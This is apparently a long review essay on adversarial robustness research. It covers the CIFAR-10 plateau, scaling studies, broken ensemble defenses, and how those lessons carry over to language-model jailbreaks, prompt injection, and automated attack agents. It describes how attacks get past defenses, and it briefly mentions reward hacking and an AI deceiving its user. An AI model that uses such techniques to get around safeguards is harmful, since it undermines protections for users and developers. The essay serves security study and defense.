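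In the post, Carlini guesses that such papers get through because people don't realize how hard the problem is. A reviewer who knew no theory would still ask an expert to check a paper claiming to prove P = NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, but reviewers are less suspicious of robustness claims. Carlini also says the field is in a "mid-life crisis of sorts". Between 2013 and 2016, researchers chose a few problems that looked tractable but turned out to be very hard. Machine learning then became useful, so they also had to protect real systems while the toy problems were still unsolved.

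These cases are strong evidence of bad reviewing, but they show little about how far the best researchers had got. Carlini acknowledged this objection in the talk, then turned to the best results.

### The best scores on CIFAR-10

Carlini showed a chart of the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 over time. Accuracy rose steadily up to 2020, and Carlini had been optimistic. Extending that trend would have given about 90% by 2024, but Carlini said that "we plateaued" instead.

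The chart used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020. It has no settings to tune, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that is unaffected by inflated logits, such as those produced by defensive distillation. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the changes that worsen the model's prediction. According to Talluri's *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and got lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than ten points.

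RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its maintainers try to keep out defenses that rely on gradient masking, and they lower a score if somebody finds a stronger attack. One 2021 model's score dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% this way.

The table shows the best model from each year at a bound of 8/255. The figures up to 2024 are from RobustBench. The 2025 figure is from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own model.

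| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same model on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| 2025 | 75.0% | 95.8% |

The 2018 entry is the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, who reported 45.8%. Years of better attacks have lowered that figure by less than two points.

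The best score barely moved from 2020 to 2022, so "plateau" fits those years. It is too strong for 2020 to 2024 as a whole, when the share of images that the best model got wrong under attack fell from 34% to 25%. Progress still slowed sharply after 2020. Carlini drew the chart on a logit scale, which stretches distances near 100% so that a steady trend can continue without passing it. On that scale, extending the 2018–2020 trend gives about 92% accuracy under attack in 2024, close to Carlini's estimate, and the actual gains after 2020 came at about a quarter of the earlier pace.

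The record has not improved since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 models in this category of RobustBench in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting models, but the 2025 result did not beat the record either.

Bunzel also measured how much robustness reduces accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the best standard classifier gets 99.5% of them right and the most robust model gets 93.6%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. The gap was larger in 2018.

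Much of the later improvement came from extra training images made by diffusion models. The 2023 record used 50 million of them. Wu and colleagues write that earlier work on loss functions and network designs had ended in "stagnation" because it neglected the data. Their own gain came largely from scale, with their larger model reaching 72.2% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 75.0% after 10,000.

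*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the 2024 record in a different way, by adding a step to the previous best model after training. The step replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised the score from 73.7% to 75.3%. The step has a zero gradient for every value it flattens, so the 1.6-point gain is an obvious target for an adaptive attack.

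### What more computing power could achieve

The model that Amini and colleagues improved came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether the problem remained unsolved only because nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For perfect generated images it reduces to

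L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get. Lower-quality images raise both B and E.

The formula showed that earlier record-holders had used networks too large for their datasets. With the same computing budget as one of them, a network less than a third of the size scored 71.6%, compared with the earlier network's 70.7%. A bigger budget gave 73.7%.

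Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. They also put human performance at about 90%, and reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best model needed. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained and assumes that training methods stay the same.

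They then looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label them. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A change within the 8/255 bound is hard to notice in a large photograph, but CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and an attack on a robust network can visibly change what they show.

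This means 100% is the wrong target for the benchmark. In the talk, Carlini said that any five-year-old can solve the task, which is not true of these images. But the invalid images explain only 7 of the 26 percentage points that the model was missing. Leaving them out raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The human estimate is rough because it comes from three people and assumes that they would have correctly labeled every image the network got right.

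Later work on scale has not changed this picture much. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports 78.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 after adding a million generated images, but the benefit of more data eventually fades unless the network grows too. This score is not directly comparable with the AutoAttack scores above. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that its attacks' average success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Those attacks used random noise, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than a white-box attack.

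Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the remaining gap. They estimated how many independent directions the set of images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence extends in. For an ordinary network, the set extended in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can move an image of a dog into the "cat" set. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. This is a correlation, so the smaller sets could be a result of robustness rather than its cause.

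### Ensemble everything everywhere

Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the field needed better algorithms and network designs, since scale alone would not be enough. A few months later Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defense without adversarial training. They gave the network several copies of each image at once, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, with random noise and small shifts. They also attached classifiers to the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers unchanged. They combined these predictions with a rule they named CrossMax, which kept any single layer from dominating by, for example, using the third-highest score for each class instead of the average.

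Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. With light adversarial training added, they reported 78% and 51%, which would have been records. The defense also seemed to have meaningful gradients. When they used the gradients to alter an image toward a class, the result looked to people like that class.

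Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, found in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that the defense masked its gradients anyway. In one test, they rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of these examples. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that easier model, and used the results as starting points for attacking the full defense. They also averaged gradients over many random draws and restarted the attack several times.

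Their first results contained an error, which Fort (2025) documented in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Each restart measured the 8/255 limit from the previous altered image instead of the original, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Tramèr publicly apologized, and Zhang and colleagues issued a corrected version with three more authors.

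| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Zhang and colleagues, first adaptive attack (with the error) | 4% | 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |

The two AutoAttack figures for CIFAR-10 differ because Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with the released code, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan used larger models and longer training. The released code also did not include the adversarially trained version, so these results do not directly refute the 78% figure.

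The correction matters more for CIFAR-100, where random guessing gives 1% accuracy and the defense kept 14% under attack. Fort tested a stronger version of the defense with a correctly bounded attack and got a preliminary figure of over 20%. Both figures are far below the 45% that the best adversarially trained model achieves on that dataset. A high AutoAttack score is also not enough to show that a new kind of defense is robust, since AutoAttack missed most of the adversarial examples for this one.

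Like Bartoldson and colleagues, Fort found that some of the successful attacks also fool people. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels. The audience overwhelmingly made the same mistakes as the model, labeling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain.

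## The warning extended to language models, 2024–2026

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, after showing the plateau on CIFAR-10, Carlini turned to the alignment researchers in the audience. As he understood their problem, a model can look aligned when people ask it ordinary questions and still give harmful answers when somebody asks in the right way. He warned them that "you're going to lose" if the problem they choose is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem", and advised them to choose one that isn't.

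Any problem that requires a model to behave correctly on every input an attacker can construct includes the adversarial example problem. One such problem is making a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb, no matter how someone asks.

Carlini gave an example of a better choice, which the talk had not included, in a guest lecture at Harvard in autumn 2025. Cakar, a student on the course, summarized the lecture in published notes. The example concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads for its user. The designer splits the work between two models. One reads the untrusted document but has no permission to act, and the other can act but never sees the document. A hidden instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger may fool the first model, but that model cannot send email.

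CaMeL, a defense for AI agents, also works by restricting what a fooled model can do. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes it as a layer of rules that checks each action against the origin of the data involved, without retraining the model. But CaMeL writes the agent's plans in a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyze in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information can flow. Separating the models also doesn't stop the first one from returning a false summary.

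### Adversaries and chance

Carlini told the audience that his argument also matters to people who do not worry about attackers, because an adversary is a good way to estimate the worst case. If someone trying to make a model fail cannot do it, he said, "randomness alone is also not going to make it work."

This is sound if the adversary can choose any input that could arise by chance, and if no such input causes a failure. Both conditions are hard to meet. An adversary who must stay within 8/255 of a given photograph can't choose a new photograph, yet even the most robust classifiers get some new photographs wrong. An attacker who finds no failure has not proved that none exists, as the broken image defenses showed. The first condition is especially hard to meet in Carlini's own example, a model that happens to discover how to deceive its user, because the deception might depend on circumstances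 that testers cannot reproduce, such as months of real use.

A successful attack is weak evidence that a system will misbehave on its own. As the linear example showed, a deliberate perturbation can move a model's score far more than random noise of the same size, so a classifier can be defenseless against an attacker and still almost never fail by accident. Training falls between attack and accident. It selects for whatever behavior earns a reward, which can include exploiting a flaw in the grading, even though nobody intends an attack.

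### Text and images

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR.AI, asked in a question submitted to the 2024 talk whether text would be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might be, because there are far fewer possible prompts than possible images. An image classifier takes about a million continuous numbers as input, while a prompt of a thousand words is roughly a thousand choices from 100,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words), which still allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

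Carlini was more concerned about evaluation. He could find out in two days whether an image defense worked, but he did not think anyone knew how to do this for a language model.

By the Harvard lecture, he sounded a little more hopeful about the problem itself. In Cakar's paraphrase, Carlini still considered it really hard, but not as hard as for images, because attackers don't have direct access to a language model's gradients and because researchers had set up the image problem in a way that favored the attacker. The point about gradients applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private.

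### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Carlini developed the warning in a position paper with Javier Rando, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025). They argue that the problems researchers now study are less clearly defined than the old ones and harder to solve and evaluate. In the February 2025 version, they warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress". For the 2026 ICML conference, they changed this to "may be failing" and chose a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The new title goes further than their argument, since they allow that models may have become better at resisting typical attacks.

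An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and no pixel value has changed by more than a set limit, such as 8/255. A computer can check both conditions. Without this limit, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as an attack. A jailbreak gets a language model to produce content that its developer trained it to refuse, and nobody has a formula for harmful content. There is also no natural limit on the prompt, because the developer wants no prompt to produce such content. It is also unclear what should count as success, because a model that repeats a harmful passage its user has just typed has produced harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

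Attackers may also be allowed to fine-tune a language model (train it further). In image research, this would make the attack trivial, since anyone can train a classifier to give wrong answers.

Jailbreaks are also harder to search for. PGD works on images because pixel values vary almost continuously and the loss measures how wrong the answer is. Text consists of separate tokens, and no loss function measures harm, so researchers optimize a rough substitute. Rando and colleagues described the result as close to random search and wrote that human experts still found better attacks than any program. This also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack to train against. A certified defense needs a limit on what the attacker can change. Without these, defenders of language models mostly train on known attacks, add filters or randomly alter the input.

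Researchers score an attack on a classifier by counting wrong labels, but they usually score a jailbreak by having another language model judge the answer. The judge may count any answer except a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and an attack that fools the model may also fool the judge. A defense that uses the same judge as its own filter will automatically get a perfect score. Researchers must also check that the defended model is still useful, because a model can block every attack by refusing every request. Developers of commercial models often update them without announcing it, so other researchers can't be sure they are repeating an experiment on the same system.

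Unlearning, which tries to remove something a model has learned, has changed in similar ways. With classifiers, the goal was to remove the influence of one training example, leaving a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. That goal is exactly defined, and exact solutions exist. With language models, the goal is to remove a whole subject, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, but keep the biology and virology close to it, and nobody can draw that line precisely. The removal may also have to survive an attacker who fine-tunes the model to bring the knowledge back. Training a comparison model that never saw the subject is very expensive. A model that no longer gives the information may also still have it in its weights.

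In the 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Carlini described helping students break models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. The lessons from adversarial examples carried over, but many of the techniques had to be different, and the students had to do a lot of work.

### Objections to the position paper

In the position paper, Rando and colleagues also discuss an opposing view, that the problems have become harder only because researchers are finally working on real security instead of toy problems. They don't reject this, but they want each paper to state whether it is about real-world security or meant to advance scientific understanding. In their view, the first kind can usefully show that people can make a deployed model cause harm, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. The second kind should choose a formal sub-problem, as image researchers did with norm bounds. They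 admit that the image sub-problem is still unsolved after a decade, but argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully defined problems have little hope with vaguer ones.

Working on a precise sub-problem makes results easier to check, but the sub-problem can be the wrong one. Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that norm bounds had little to do with what real attackers did. The argument from easy problems to hard ones also assumes that the hard problem includes the easy one, and Carlini advised alignment researchers to find problems where that assumption is false.

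Another view is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a chatbot should never explain how to build explosives, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard to define what a chatbot must never reveal and to test whether it does. Some researchers try to detect harmful behavior from a model's internal activations and block it. Similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks, and Rando and colleagues cite work that had already defeated some of the language-model versions.

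Developers can answer that they don't need a perfect model if several layers of safeguards make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues grant that this approach has protected users, but object that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. In his March 2025 post about leaving Google, Carlini likewise argued for openness, writing that research on security flaws in machine learning should be public by default because the field needed to progress further and sooner than any one organization could manage alone.

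The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

### Evidence since the position paper

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defenses of language models, with success rates above 90% against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Under Pressure*). Much the same happened to image defenses in 2018 and 2020.

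Weak testing is still a problem. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, reports that every adaptive attack failed on two benchmarks. For a third benchmark, it omits the results of one adaptive attack because the attack did little better than the ordinary ones. The paper acknowledges that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. Until someone runs them, the zero success rates may reflect either a strong defense or weak attacks.

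Layered safeguards have done better. At Harvard, Carlini described a system from Anthropic, where he now worked, in which one classifier screens the user's messages and another screens the model's answers. According to Cakar, a couple of thousand people tried to break it, and only a few got past every layer on the most dangerous questions. Carlini called the system a patch, but said the world essentially runs on patches.

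In the same lecture he called security evaluations in machine learning "ill-defined". A cryptography paper would be rejected immediately if it reported only that people on Twitter had failed to break a cipher in a few hours. The test of Anthropic's classifiers was far more serious, but it also measured how well a particular group of people did in a limited time.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026) reported that four hardened models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, resisted every ready-made attack in its comparison. This is progress since 2024, when Carlini could list the well-known jailbreaks and say that all of them worked. But the defenses that failed in October 2025 had also done well against ready-made attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how these models would do against new attacks designed for them.

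The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes a FAR.AI leaderboard as the first systematic comparison of the misuse safeguards that leading developers ship. Gleave argues that people put enormous effort into measuring what models can do but essentially none into measuring whether the safeguards hold.

Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring how much computation an attack needs to succeed half the time. The usual score doesn't distinguish a model broken on the first attempt from one broken only on the tenth. Older branches of security have long rated systems by the work needed to break them.

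They tested ten open models with three kinds of attack and allowed ten attempts. Against a gradient-based attack, a model with 7 billion parameters took about 20 times as much computation to break as one with half a billion, partly because a larger model takes more computation to run. Against a template attack, which uses stock prompts and needs little computation, the larger model took only 2.8 times as much, and the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Further training did not always help. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time against Tulu 3 after its first stage of fine-tuning, but 90% of the time after its last.

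Raffel (2026), in *Updates, April 2026*, calls the work, which he co-authored, a first step toward asking whether an attack is worth the attacker's effort. The measure suits safeguards that delay attackers without stopping all of them. But it has the same weakness as robust accuracy, because it records the effort required for the attacks that researchers tried, and a better attack could require much less.

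### Automating the attacks

Much of the pessimism about evaluation comes from the shortage of people who can do it well. But Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that he usually breaks an image defense by going through a long list of things he has broken before and looking for the pattern that fits. He said this is usually not new science, and it sounds like work that AI could do.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether language models can break defenses against adversarial examples on their own. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct image-classifier defenses with public code. They could not get most of the code to run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 real defenses that had been rewritten to be easy to analyze for a self-study course Carlini co-wrote.

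An AI agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within a max-norm bound. A defense counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the normal level, so the test needs no judge. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works through four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real defenses this agent got through each step with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the March 2025 version.

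| Step | Defenses |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Attack it with the fast gradient sign method | 13 |
| Attack it with PGD | 11 |

Gradient masking stopped the agent much as it had stopped human researchers. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with a made-up gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

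In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defenses. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two models broke similar shares of the exercises (79% and 75%). A model's score on the exercises is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will do on real research code.

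These scores are more than a year old and probably far too low for current models. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents working without human help had developed algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, although new ideas were rare. In April, Carlini discussed AI's progress in ordinary software security in Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), after showing that Claude Opus 4.6 could find and exploit vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. In July, Green's *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) discussed Claude Mythos's attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme and its improved attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher.

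Automation therefore casts doubt on the position paper's claim that the best attacks come from human experts, in cases where a program can check whether an attack worked. These cases include image defenses and prompt injection tests in which an agent either sends the forbidden email or doesn't. Automated attacks could also ease the shortage of qualified reviewers that Carlini complained about in 2020. In the March 2025 tests, attacking a defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so a conference could afford to attack every defense submitted to it. Automation does not solve the problem of defining a harmful answer, because an AI attacker needs a definition before it can check whether it has succeeded. And when an AI attacker fails to break a defense, a better one may still succeed.
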